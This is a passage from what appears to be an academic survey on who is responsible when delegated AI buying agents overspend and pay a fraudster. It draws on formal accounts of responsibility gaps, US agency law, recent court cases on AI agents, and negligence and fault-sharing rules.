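Both gaps and diffusion can be undesirable. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, warn that diffusion encourages people to blame each other or leave a problem to someone else. To show how the order of decisions affects both, they use the example of a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. The rules require a woman and a man to wear costumes of the same colour. Each dancer has a red, a white and a blue costume, and the three turn up in different colours.

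| Order of choice | Responsible for the disqualification |
|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

If the dancers choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee a match. If Ann goes first, either man can match her. If she goes last, she can always match one of the men, but neither man can guarantee a match when he chooses before her.

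Order helps less with the buying agents. If they pay at the same moment, none of them is ever responsible for a loss of more than $5,000. If they pay in turn and can see earlier payments, a gap remains only when P₁ and P₂ both pay. If P₁ declines, P₂ and P₃ can each prevent the harm, and if only P₂ declines, P₃ can prevent it. Changing the agents' order would not help, because they all have the same options.

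Sometimes no order helps. In many US states, a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner's life. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. But the board could not have saved the prisoner by itself either, because the governor might have refused. The same problem arises if the governor decides first.

F could instead add a person at the end who sees all the requested payments together and can block any of them. This reviewer could always keep the total within $5,000, so she would be responsible for any larger loss. But the definition would count her as responsible even if she had hundreds of requests to approve and no time to read them.

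Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone knows all earlier choices, a yes-or-no decision never leaves a responsibility gap if and only if every path includes a point at which some party can guarantee either result. They call this an *elected dictatorship*. In one of their examples, a dean can decide a matter or leave it to a majority vote of a three-person committee. No committee member can guarantee a result alone, so none is ever responsible. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, since the dean could have decided the opposite.

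The theorem requires so much power because someone must be responsible whether the outcome is yes or no. To launch certain American nuclear missiles, the President must give the order and two officers must turn their keys at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch, since each could have stopped it. If the missiles are not launched, nobody is responsible, since none of the three could have guaranteed a launch. This is a gap under Naumov and Tao's definition, but it matters only if failing to launch is also a harm. F needs someone to answer for large losses, not for their absence. O could have prevented a large loss but could not have guaranteed one, so it was not a dictator.

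### How hard it is to check a design

Suppose n agents each act once, in a fixed order, and know what the earlier agents did. If harm occurs, agent i is responsible when

*there is* an action of agent i such that, *for all* actions of agents i + 1 to n, no harm occurs.

To rule out gaps, a designer must show that for every course of events that ends in harm, at least one agent meets this condition. The full question has the form "for all", "there is", "for all". Computer scientists rank such problems in the *polynomial hierarchy* and expect each further alternation to make them harder. Jiang and Naumov prove that ruling out gaps is complete for the third level, meaning that it is as hard as any problem there. Ruling out diffusion is complete for the second level. Surprisingly, so is ruling out both together, which makes it easier in this sense than ruling out gaps alone.

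These results apply when a short formula describes the system. If a designer instead lists every possible course of events, a computer can check for gaps in time polynomial in the length of the list, but thirty agents with one yes-or-no choice each can already produce a list of more than a billion outcomes. Building in a party that can always prevent the harm is usually easier than searching a finished system for gaps.

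Mohsen and Naumov consider some diffusion of responsibility useful, because agents that can each prevent a harm can make up for one another's errors. They define *k-oversight* as having at least k agents responsible for each harmful outcome. They prove that if any distribution of control over the decisions achieves this, then one with only k agents does too. An algorithm can find such a distribution in time polynomial in the number of possible situations.

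For F's three possible payments, their method divides the decisions between two agents. One decides on payments until one has gone through, and the other decides on any after that. Either can keep the loss to $4,500 or less by always declining, so both are responsible if F loses more than $5,000. No division of these decisions makes three agents responsible in every such case. Both agents could still fail, though, if they read the same forged record.

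### Responsibility for a gap

When nobody could have prevented a harm, there is a responsibility gap, but someone may have been able to prevent the gap itself. Suppose nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. If the organisers had assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If they had not, there is a gap, and the chair is responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call responsibility for a gap *second-order responsibility*. If nobody could have prevented the gap either, someone may have third-order responsibility for this second gap, and so on.

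In F's case, P₁ and P₂ both have second-order responsibility for the loss of more than $5,000. If P₁ had declined, a loss that large would have occurred only if P₂ and P₃ both paid, and both would have been responsible. If P₂ had declined, P₃ could have prevented the harm. P₃ has no second-order responsibility, because the gap already existed when its turn came.

Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once in order, and the harm was avoidable, some agent is responsible at order n or lower. For three agents, this means third order at most, while an earlier and more general result by Shi, who introduced higher-order responsibility in 2024, guarantees only seventh order. Checking whether responsibility up to order d closes every responsibility gap is complete for level 2d + 1 of the polynomial hierarchy, so it quickly becomes harder as d increases.

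Other definitions also fill the gap, but they make different agents responsible. Mohsen and Naumov describe responsibility for *seeing to* a harm, which falls on whoever removed the last chance of avoiding it. Group responsibility falls on the smallest groups that could have prevented the harm by acting together.

| Definition | Responsible buying agents when F loses more than $5,000 |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | None |
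| Second-order | P₁ and P₂ |
| Seeing to the harm | P₂ |
| Group | Any two of the three, as a group |

The three agents made the same mistake and differ only in the order of their payments, which seems a weak reason for treating P₁ more severely than P₃. Second-order responsibility always lets F name someone, but for the different failing of leaving nobody able to prevent the loss.

### What each party knew

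So far, every party has known what the others had already done. Naumov and Tao also consider Bob, who must draw one of two straws without knowing which is short. He could have drawn the other straw, but it would be odd to blame him for choosing the wrong one. Researchers therefore require that a party also know which strategy would prevent the harm. Naumov and Tao argue that it can be enough for the party to know that it will learn the strategy in time. Under their account of responsibility with incomplete information, the gap-free systems lie strictly between two versions of elected dictatorship.

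This requirement excuses Bob but not P₁. P₁ could not tell that the account number was forged, but it could know that declining would keep a fraudster from getting its $4,500, whether or not the number was forged. It therefore remains responsible for the loss of its own payment. More generally, anyone who can avoid a harm by doing nothing always has a strategy that requires no knowledge of the facts.

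Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, replaces the power to prevent with three conditions:

- *Control.* The agent had control over its action. For an AI system, Beckers counts any action that results from the correct operation of its program.
- *Causation.* The action caused the outcome.
- *Knowledge.* The agent believed that another action could have let it avoid responsibility.

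Beckers bases his definition of causation on a test used in law and philosophy. An action causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual facts that guarantees the outcome, and the other facts in the set would not guarantee it on their own. He traces causes through intermediate steps and also requires that some alternative action would not have caused the outcome by the same route. If two snipers hit a victim at the same instant, both cause the death, although neither could have prevented it. If one bullet arrives first and the victim's fall makes the other miss, only the sniper whose bullet hit causes the death.

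Any two of the payments guarantee that F loses more than $5,000, but one alone does not. If the payments arrive together, all three are causes. If they arrive one after another, P₃ is like the slower sniper, because F has already lost $9,000. Beckers's causal condition can therefore identify agents that any agent-by-agent test of prevention would miss.

His full definition makes the knowledge condition precise. Let Pr be the agent's own estimate, before acting, of how likely something is if it takes a given action. An agent that did *a* meets the condition if it had an alternative *b* such that either

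- Pr(harm if *a*) > Pr(harm if *b*), or
- the two are equal, and Pr(*a* causes the harm) > Pr(*b* causes the harm).

The second line covers a member of a firing squad who is certain that the others will shoot. Holding fire would keep this soldier from causing the prisoner's death, even though it would not make the death less likely. Similarly, a buying agent would not be excused because the other two were going to overspend anyway.

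If P₁ assigned zero probability to forgery, it fails the condition and is not responsible for the fraud. A probability of 1% is enough to meet the condition, but the degree of responsibility is then small. Beckers measures this degree by how much the action raised the probability of harm, compared with the best alternative, plus a weight α times any increase in the probability of causing the harm. For P₁'s own payment, at 1%, this gives 0.01 + 0.01α.

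The condition also separates Alice from O. She had set a total limit of $5,000, so she had little reason to expect a larger loss. O had read her instruction but issued limits that added up to $15,000. However, F would have to establish what probabilities O assigned, and it is not obvious how to do that for a language model. Relying on actual beliefs also favours careless agents, since an agent that never considers forgery escapes the responsibility that one with a slight doubt would bear. Negligence law avoids this result because its test is what was foreseeable.

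### A number for each party

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an outcome came to depending on one party's action. If the action was a cause, its *degree of responsibility* is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this action. If the action was not a cause, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each vote for the winner was already decisive, so the degree is 1.

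The next table applies the measure to the buying agents, treating their payments as simultaneous.

| Harm | Other payments that would have to change | Degree of each agent | Could each agent have prevented it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F loses any money | 2 | 1/3 | No |
| F loses more than $5,000 | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| F loses more than $10,000 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The measure gives the buying agents some responsibility even where counterfactual responsibility leaves a gap. O's degree of responsibility for the loss of more than $5,000 is 1, because O could have prevented it by splitting the budget, with nothing else changed. Alice's is also 1 if she was free not to delegate. The five degrees add up to 3.5, so they are not shares and cannot be used directly to divide compensation.

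The result also depends on how much detail the model includes. If it records the order of payments, P₃'s degree of responsibility for the loss of more than $5,000 falls to 0. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw stones at a bottle. Both children count as causes in a simple model, but only Suzy does if the model records that her stone hit first.

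They define *degree of blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to have, given what it considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and kill him, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each has degree of blame 1/10 if each thinks all the rifles were equally likely to have the live bullet.

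Suppose P₁ thought there was a 10% chance that the account was forged, and was sure that the other agents would pay into it too. Its degree of blame for the loss of more than $5,000 would be 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. If the supplier record showed that someone had changed the bank details the day before, perhaps P₁ should have put the chance at 60%, which would raise its blame to 0.3.

Chockler and Halpern leave open which of these figures to use. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. His blame is 0 if judged by what he believed, but high if judged by what he would have known had he read the literature and tested the patient. Their definitions also leave out the agent's intentions and the alternative actions open to it, though Chockler and Halpern say moral judgement seems to need both.

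### Risk along a chain

An agent can also act badly without causing any harm. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) define responsibility for the risk itself. Under one definition, a party is responsible if it knew how to lower the risk and did not. Under another, it is responsible only if it raised the risk and knew how to avoid doing so.

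In one example, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and three treatments would reduce this to 55%, 30% or 10%. An adviser that picks the 30% treatment has not raised the risk, but it is responsible under the lowest-risk definition because the 10% treatment was available. This definition can be too strict. It would make a self-driving car responsible for continuing at normal speed, because parking would be safer.

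O raised the risk of a large loss by issuing three full limits, and this would be true even if no fraudster had appeared. If F can show that O knew how to avoid this risk, F could hold O responsible before losing any money. The lowest-risk definition would also make Alice responsible whenever she knew that doing the buying herself would be even slightly safer.

The logic is less suited to long chains. Its basic definitions compare the present state with the state one step earlier, and covering any larger fixed number of steps requires nesting the formula inside itself. Gladyshev and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot express "at some point in the past" without fixing the number of steps. An investigator could write the formula for Alice's purchase because its steps are known. A general rule for future chains would need a maximum length, which a depth limit on delegation could help to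 provide.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The gaps described so far come from how a group divides its decisions, and they could arise if every agent were human. Naumov and Tao distinguish them from gaps that arise because a machine is not a moral agent. Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for such gaps in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which concerns machines that learn. It runs roughly as follows:

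1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine follows rules that it acquired from experience, and neither its maker nor its operator wrote these rules or can fully predict their effects.
3. So the maker and the operator lack the control that responsibility requires.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
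5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The second premise fits P₁ fairly well. M trained the model and G configured the agent, but neither could have predicted how the agent would respond to one particular supplier record. The first premise is easier to attack. A dog's owner cannot predict when or whom it will bite, but can know that it might bite and keep it on a lead. M and G could also know that agents sometimes trust false data. Matthias's argument is strongest for kinds of harm that nobody could have anticipated, which do not include payment fraud.

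Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) use indirect responsibility to reject the conclusion. If designers, manufacturers or regulators failed to take reasonable precautions, they are to blame for that failure. If everyone took such precautions, nobody is to blame for the harm, and no blame is missing. They think the real problem is machines that are riskier than they should be. This reply works best when someone can identify the missing precaution. It is weaker when a hundred people each contributed a little to an unsafe system, which scholars of organisations call the problem of many hands.

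Champagne and Tonkens (2015) reply that a person can accept responsibility in advance for what a machine will do, even without controlling each act. They were writing about senior officers and military robots, but a director at G could make the same commitment about buying agents. This gives F someone to hold to account, though it does not show that the director did anything wrong. Tigard (2021) denies that there is a gap, arguing that ordinary practices of responsibility are flexible and include demanding explanations and correcting behaviour as well as blame. Königs (2022) asks why a gap would be so bad if it existed.

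One could also reject the fourth premise. Beckers's conditions require only a minimal kind of agency, so P₁ could meet them. But he treats responsibility as weaker than blame, and calling P₁ responsible in this sense would not give F anyone who could pay. Jiang and Naumov, in their article on gaps and diffusion, apply their definitions to both people and machines, but add that responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers for now.

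Matthias's kind of gap makes the other kind worse. In the original purchase, Alice and O were the two parties in the chain that could have prevented the loss of more than $5,000. If only people can be responsible, Alice alone must answer for limits that O set. If F also made using O compulsory, she had no choice. The remaining candidates for responsibility are the people who made that rule or chose the default limits, and none of them appears in the delegation chain.

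## Agency law: when a principal answers for agents and sub-agents

Courts often make a company pay for harm that nobody in the company could have prevented, so a victim can be compensated even when nobody is morally responsible. One source of this liability is *agency law*, the rules under which one person's acts change the legal position of another. In the United States these rules come mainly from court decisions, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) summarises. Courts often rely on the Restatement, although it is not itself law.

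An agency relationship arises when a principal shows that it wants an agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent agrees. Control is essential. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, describes a company that gave a website operator $8,000 in sponsorship. The operator published an allegedly defamatory email, but the company was not liable because the agreement gave it no right to control what appeared on the site.

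### Actual and apparent authority

An agent has *actual authority* for an act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to do the act. Suppose Alice tells a human assistant to buy chairs from any approved supplier, and he learns that one of them has just gone bankrupt. He cannot reasonably believe she wants him to pay that supplier in advance, so he has no actual authority to do it. The five-part grant would still allow the payment, because the supplier is on the approved list.

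*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a hypothetical user who tells an AI agent to invest $100,000 and make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, how often it should report or whether it may delegate. If the agent were human, a court would fill these gaps by considering what the agent could reasonably have believed the user wanted.

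Under *apparent authority*, a person without actual authority can bind a principal if the other side reasonably believes the person has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did.

DeMott illustrates this with a case from 1917. Thomas Edison's record company held recitals at which singers performed live beside their own recordings. The company had authorised its agent to promise the singers only payment from each recital's revenue, but he hired them on the unconditional terms usual in the music business. The court held the company to those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect that the agent's authority was restricted.

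In a 2006 case, a man with a Recovery Express email address arranged to buy old railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The address showed some connection with the company, but not that he had authority to buy railcars for it. If an address were enough, the court observed, even a night watchman who had one could sign the same contracts as the president.

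Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If Alice dismisses a human buyer on Thursday morning, his actual authority ends once he has notice. But a supplier who has dealt with him for years and hasn't heard about the dismissal can still hold F to an order he places that afternoon. A payment service that checks for revocation would refuse his request, so a buyer's credential can stop working while he still has the legal power to bind F.

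A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. If the buyer ordered tables without any authority, and F kept them knowing all the important facts, the order would bind F as if F had authorised it from the start. The delegation logics have no equivalent, because an enforcement point decides from the grants that exist when the request arrives.

### Who answers for a sub-agent

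A *sub-agent* is a person an agent appoints to do something the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs actual or apparent authority to appoint one, and is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. The sub-agent is then an agent of both the principal and the appointing agent.

Suppose F hires a purchasing broker, who passes the job to a second broker with F's permission. If the second broker carelessly pays a fraudster, F can hold the first broker responsible without showing that he chose the second one badly. This resembles axiom Q, which passes responsibility up a chain, but here the responsibility comes from the appointment, and the first broker owes it only to F.

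The rule does not apply when an agent merely hires someone on the principal's behalf. If Alice recruits an assistant for F, the assistant is F's employee and not Alice's sub-agent, so she does not answer for the assistant's mistakes just because she hired him. The delegation records might look the same for an employee and a sub-agent, since in each case they would show F's agent giving authority to another person.

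The right to appoint sub-agents also differs from the depth limit in a grant, which makes any further delegation invalid once no depth is left. In law, a supplier could hold F to an order from a local buyer even if F had privately told its broker to do everything himself. This could happen if F had told its suppliers that the broker works through local buyers, and the supplier did not know about the private instruction.

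### Employees and forbidden acts

*Vicarious liability* makes an employer liable for an employee's torts, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A tort is a wrong, such as negligence or fraud, for which the victim can sue. The Restatement defines an employee as an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the agent does the work.

The employer is liable only for torts an employee commits within the *scope of employment*. That scope covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

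An act can be within the scope of employment even if the employer has forbidden it. If F bans its delivery drivers from using their phones, and one hits a cyclist while texting a customer about a delivery, F is still liable. If a ban were a defence, every employer could escape liability by forbidding its staff to be careless. But F would normally not be vicariously liable if the driver had taken the van to a party.

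Authority can also exist without this kind of liability. F may authorise an outside lawyer to settle a dispute, and the settlement will bind F. If the lawyer hits a cyclist on the way to a settlement meeting, F normally owes the cyclist nothing, because the lawyer is not F's employee and F has no control over how she works.

### Why a program is not an agent in law

Under these rules, a principal or an agent must be a person, a term that includes companies. DeMott explains that a computer program can be neither, because it cannot hold rights or owe duties. Common law treats it as an *instrumentality* of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. Powell reads the Restatement the same way, but expects truly autonomous systems to test its definition of a person.

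DeMott was writing about programs that made transactions within fixed constraints. But her argument depends on a program's legal status, which does not change when the program becomes more capable. O and P are therefore tools in law, and the chain looks quite different to a lawyer:

| Step in the delegation chain | Likely legal description |
|---|---|
| Alice gives O a budget | F acts through Alice, its employee, who uses O as a tool |
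| O delegates to P | F uses G's service, with G as F's agent, an independent contractor or a supplier of software |
| P requests a payment | F gives an instruction, either directly or through G |

There is no sub-agent in this chain, because O cannot legally appoint anyone. If G had agreed to act as F's agent and then subcontracted the buying to another company, that company could be a sub-agent, and G would answer to F for its conduct.

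Treating programs as tools makes it easier to hold F to a transaction. An employer may escape vicarious liability if an employee goes off on business of his own, which courts call a "frolic". DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is not like such an employee. F therefore cannot disown O's messages by claiming that O was acting for itself.

However, the same treatment makes it harder to hold G liable for a careless payment. If a clerk at G had carelessly paid a forged account, G could be vicariously liable no matter how well it had trained the clerk. P is not an employee and cannot commit a tort, so F would need to show that G or someone working for it was negligent, or else rely on a contract or product claim. Some legal scholars, including Anat Lior (2020), would avoid this problem by applying employers' liability to AI systems by analogy.

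Tools also owe no loyalty. A human agent must act for the principal's benefit, obey the principal's lawful instructions and stay within actual authority, and F can bring a claim against an agent who breaches these duties. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) criticises computer science for neglecting loyalty and the position of third parties who deal with an agent. A grant can cap P's spending at $5,000, but it cannot oblige P to put F's interests ahead of a supplier's.

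### Three cases about software

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at full price and claim the discount afterwards, although another page of the website ruled this out. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

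The tribunal held that the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as a sign that companies may be liable for what their AI agents do. But the case is weak support for automatic liability, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and it found Air Canada liable for failing to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.

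*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent that had its user's permission to enter a website, but not the website owner's. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. The browser runs on the customer's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the store.

Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's store. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding strong evidence that the company was entering users' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

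The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. Judge Smith wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026) that the federal law punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". On the evidence so far, it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

The court found that Perplexity had probably not entered Amazon's computers at all, so it did not need to decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, or whether a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether a company might control its assistant in a way that amounts to entry. Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service.

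On 10 September an appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Muse's users saw a notice that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. A store could therefore turn an agent away and accuse the customer of breaking its terms, even if she had perfect proof that the agent acted for her.

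In *Mobley v. Workday*, the disputed agent is Workday, a company that sells software employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that every employer rejected him. He and three others are suing Workday for discrimination (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*).

In July 2024 the court held that the applicants had plausibly alleged that Workday was the employers' agent. They alleged that Workday's tools rejected some candidates and recommended others, which is a traditional part of hiring. By contrast, the court said, when an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

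This is consistent with DeMott's view of programs, since the alleged agent is Workday, not its software. Unlike in most contract cases, agency here exposes the agent itself to a claim, in addition to any claim against the employers it worked for.

In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, but only those whose applications went through Workday AI that an employer had switched on. The court treated Workday's software like a spreadsheet if it merely applied criteria the employer had chosen.

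The applicants have had trouble getting evidence. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which is stored in separate accounts that Workday may not freely access. By June 2026 the judge had again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. On 9 March 2027 it will hear arguments on whether the case can proceed as a full class action.

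### Electronic transactions and security procedures

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 US states have adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Despite the name, the official commentary describes such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. Under the act, two programs can form a contract even if nobody was aware of the programs' actions. F could not avoid an order for chairs merely by showing that no employee had seen it.

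UETA attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. Any kind of evidence can prove this, including the reliability of a *security procedure*, which is a method of verifying whose record or signature something is, or of detecting changes and errors. A signed delegation chain could serve this purpose, and South and colleagues compare one to a security procedure that the parties have agreed on. If F and a supplier had agreed to use such chains, the supplier could present one as evidence that an order came from F. F's obligations under the order would still depend on their agreement and the circumstances.

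The act also covers some mistakes. Suppose F and the supplier agree that each will confirm the quantity in a second message. O orders 100 chairs instead of 10, F's system sends the correct number for confirmation, and the supplier's system ignores that message. F can avoid the order for 100, because F followed the procedure and the supplier would have caught the mistake by doing the same. A signed chain would not have revealed the fraud in Alice's purchase, because the account number was already false when P signed the request.

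Bank transfers between businesses fall outside UETA and mostly come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If F and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order that passes the check generally binds F even if nobody authorised it. The bank must also follow any written instructions from F that restrict payments. If the payment service were such a bank, Alice's total limit could protect F if F had given it to the bank in writing, but not if it existed only in her message to O.

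### Does a verified chain show who is liable?

South and colleagues propose that users sign a *delegation token*, which refers to one token that identifies the user and another that identifies the AI agent. A business could then check an agent's authority directly instead of relying on appearances, which would reduce disputes about whether the agent had acted within its authority. They do not claim that a valid token settles who is liable, but their proposal suggests an argument for that conclusion:

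1. The delegation chain is authentic.
2. The act fell within the scope of the grant.
3. An act within the scope of a grant binds the person who made the grant.
4. So that person answers for the act.

Cryptography is most useful for the first premise. If the keys are secure, signatures can show that nobody has forged or altered the grants. But they do not show that the person at the start of the chain had any authority to pass on. A trainee at F could use a company key to correctly sign a root grant of $5,000. As with the email address at Recovery Express, the key would show a connection with F, but the other side would need further reason to believe that a trainee could spend F's money.

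The second premise treats the scope of a credential and the scope of legal authority as the same thing. All three payments were within the limits on the buying agents' credentials, but at most one was within what Alice had actually authorised.

The third premise is roughly right for contracts, and some statutes have a similar rule. Strydom notes that under New Zealand's Human Rights Act, whatever an agent does counts as the principal's act too, unless the agent acted without the principal's express or implied authority. The premise is often false for torts, as with the lawyer who hits a cyclist.

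Even for contracts, the premise can lead to the wrong party. Alice made the root grant on F's behalf. An employee who makes an authorised contract for a named employer does not normally become a party to it, so the contract binds F, not Alice. O made the next grant, and nothing can bind O because it is not a person.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow, because "answers for" can mean several things. If a payment binds F, F cannot reclaim the money from the payment service by arguing that nobody authorised the payment. F may still be able to recover the money from G, but may need evidence of whose error caused the loss, which a chain of grants does not provide.

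The absence of a valid chain also doesn't free anyone from liability. Edison's company had to pay the singers even though its agent had exceeded his authority, and F would have to compensate the cyclist its texting driver hit.

A weaker version of the argument works. If F and the payment service agree in advance that any request with a valid chain counts as F's request, F cannot later reject such a request because O made a mistake. The proof shows that the request met the agreement's conditions, and the agreement makes F liable.

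### What F can claim, and from whom

F's claim against the payment service would probably fail if the service followed the procedure they had agreed on. F's best chance would be a contract term that required more than a credential check, such as one obliging the service to hold several payments made in quick succession to an account whose details had just changed.

If the three agents also ordered chairs, the supplier could demand $13,500 from F, even though F has already paid that amount to the fraudster. The supplier would have received what looked like three ordinary orders from an established customer and, like Edison's singers, would have had no reason to suspect a limit that Alice had mentioned only inside F. Whether F must pay twice might depend on whose carelessness let the fraudster change the bank details. If F learned all the facts and still kept all the chairs, it would probably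 ratify any orders that had exceeded its budget.

F's claim against G depends on what G agreed to do. If G agreed to buy chairs on F's behalf and under F's control, it was F's agent and owed F duties of care and obedience. If it only supplied software that ran on F's settings, it was more like the maker of the spreadsheet. G's programs chose among suppliers and accepted the new bank details without F's help, which makes G look more like Workday as the applicants describe it.

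G might point to *Amazon v. Perplexity* and argue that F, as the user, made the payments with G's tool. But Comet ran on the customer's own computer, while the buying agents ran on G's systems and sent their requests from there. The court also limited its decision to computer-access law.

The overspending and the fraud would probably lead to different results. G got the spending limit of $5,000 per agent from F's own tool, so G could reasonably rely on it unless G had reason to suspect that the agents shared a budget. F would find it hard to blame G for the extra $8,500. F would have a stronger claim against G over the false bank details, since checking them may have been part of G's job.

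F has little basis for a claim against Alice. She had authority to make the purchase and stated the total correctly. To argue that she should have checked the limits O issued, F would have to show that checking them was part of her job.

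## Negligence, product liability and AI statutes

F's claims under agency law depend mostly on who acted for whom and what the parties had agreed, but negligence and product liability can apply between strangers. A careless driver who injures a cyclist owes him compensation even if they have never met, and the maker of a bottle that explodes may owe compensation to any bystander it injures. Both kinds of liability can therefore apply to companies that never appear in a delegation chain, and a valid grant does not by itself defeat either kind of claim.

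### Negligence, party by party

Under California's Civil Code, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except so far as the victims brought the injury on themselves. The California Legislature restated this rule in its analysis of a 2025 bill on AI. To win a negligence claim in the United States, a victim usually has to establish four things besides the loss itself:

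- *Duty.* The defendant had to take reasonable care not to cause this kind of harm to people in the victim's position.
- *Breach.* The defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have.
- *Causation.* The harm would not have happened without the breach.
- *Foreseeability.* The harm was of the kind that made the conduct careless in the first place.

F would first have to show that G owed it a duty of care, which is difficult because F lost only money. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, especially between companies with a contract, because the companies could have agreed who would bear the risk. There are exceptions, such as claims against some professionals. F might have to argue instead that G broke a contractual promise to take reasonable care, but the questions about breach and causation would be much the same.

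Courts sometimes assess breach with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, p, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < p × L

Suppose a call to confirm a supplier's new bank details costs G $10, and one in a hundred such changes is fraudulent. The expected loss on a $4,500 payment is $45, so G should make sure a person or program makes the call. If only one change in a thousand were fraudulent, the expected loss would be $4.50 and G could reasonably skip the call.

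This test applies to G's own choices, such as how it designed, tested and supervised its agents, because P cannot be negligent in law. G could not excuse itself by pointing to P's failure to detect the risk if a reasonable company would have known about it. The fraudster's crime does not necessarily excuse G either, because the purpose of checking new bank details is to prevent fraud.

| Party | Possible carelessness | Part of the loss it contributed to | Main difficulty with the claim |
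|---|---|---|---|
| G | Let its agents pay changed accounts without a check | All $13,500 | The loss is purely financial, and the contract may limit G's liability |
| M | Supplied O with a model that drops parts of instructions | The $8,500 above Alice's limit | M did not know how F would use the model, and F could have tested it |
| Payment service | Sent several payments to a recently changed account without a warning | Possibly all of it | The service followed the agreed procedure |
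| Alice | Did not check the limits O issued | The $8,500 above her limit | Checking may not have been her job |
| F | Used an orchestrator that could hand out the same budget three times | The $8,500 above Alice's limit | F is the victim, so this reduces its own claim |

### Dividing a loss among several wrongdoers

F's orchestrator contributed only to the loss above Alice's limit, so a court could treat F as not at fault for the first $5,000 and compare F's fault with the other parties' only for the remaining $8,500.

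If the court finds F 40% at fault for the $8,500, F's claim falls by $3,400, from $13,500 to $10,100. Suppose the court also finds that both G and the payment service were careless, and assigns 75% of the $10,100 to G and 25% to the payment service. How much F can collect from each depends on the state's rule for joint wrongdoers.

| Rule | F can collect from G | F can collect from the service | F recovers if G is bankrupt |
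|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $7,575 | $2,525 | $2,525 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $10,100 | Up to $10,100 | $10,100 |

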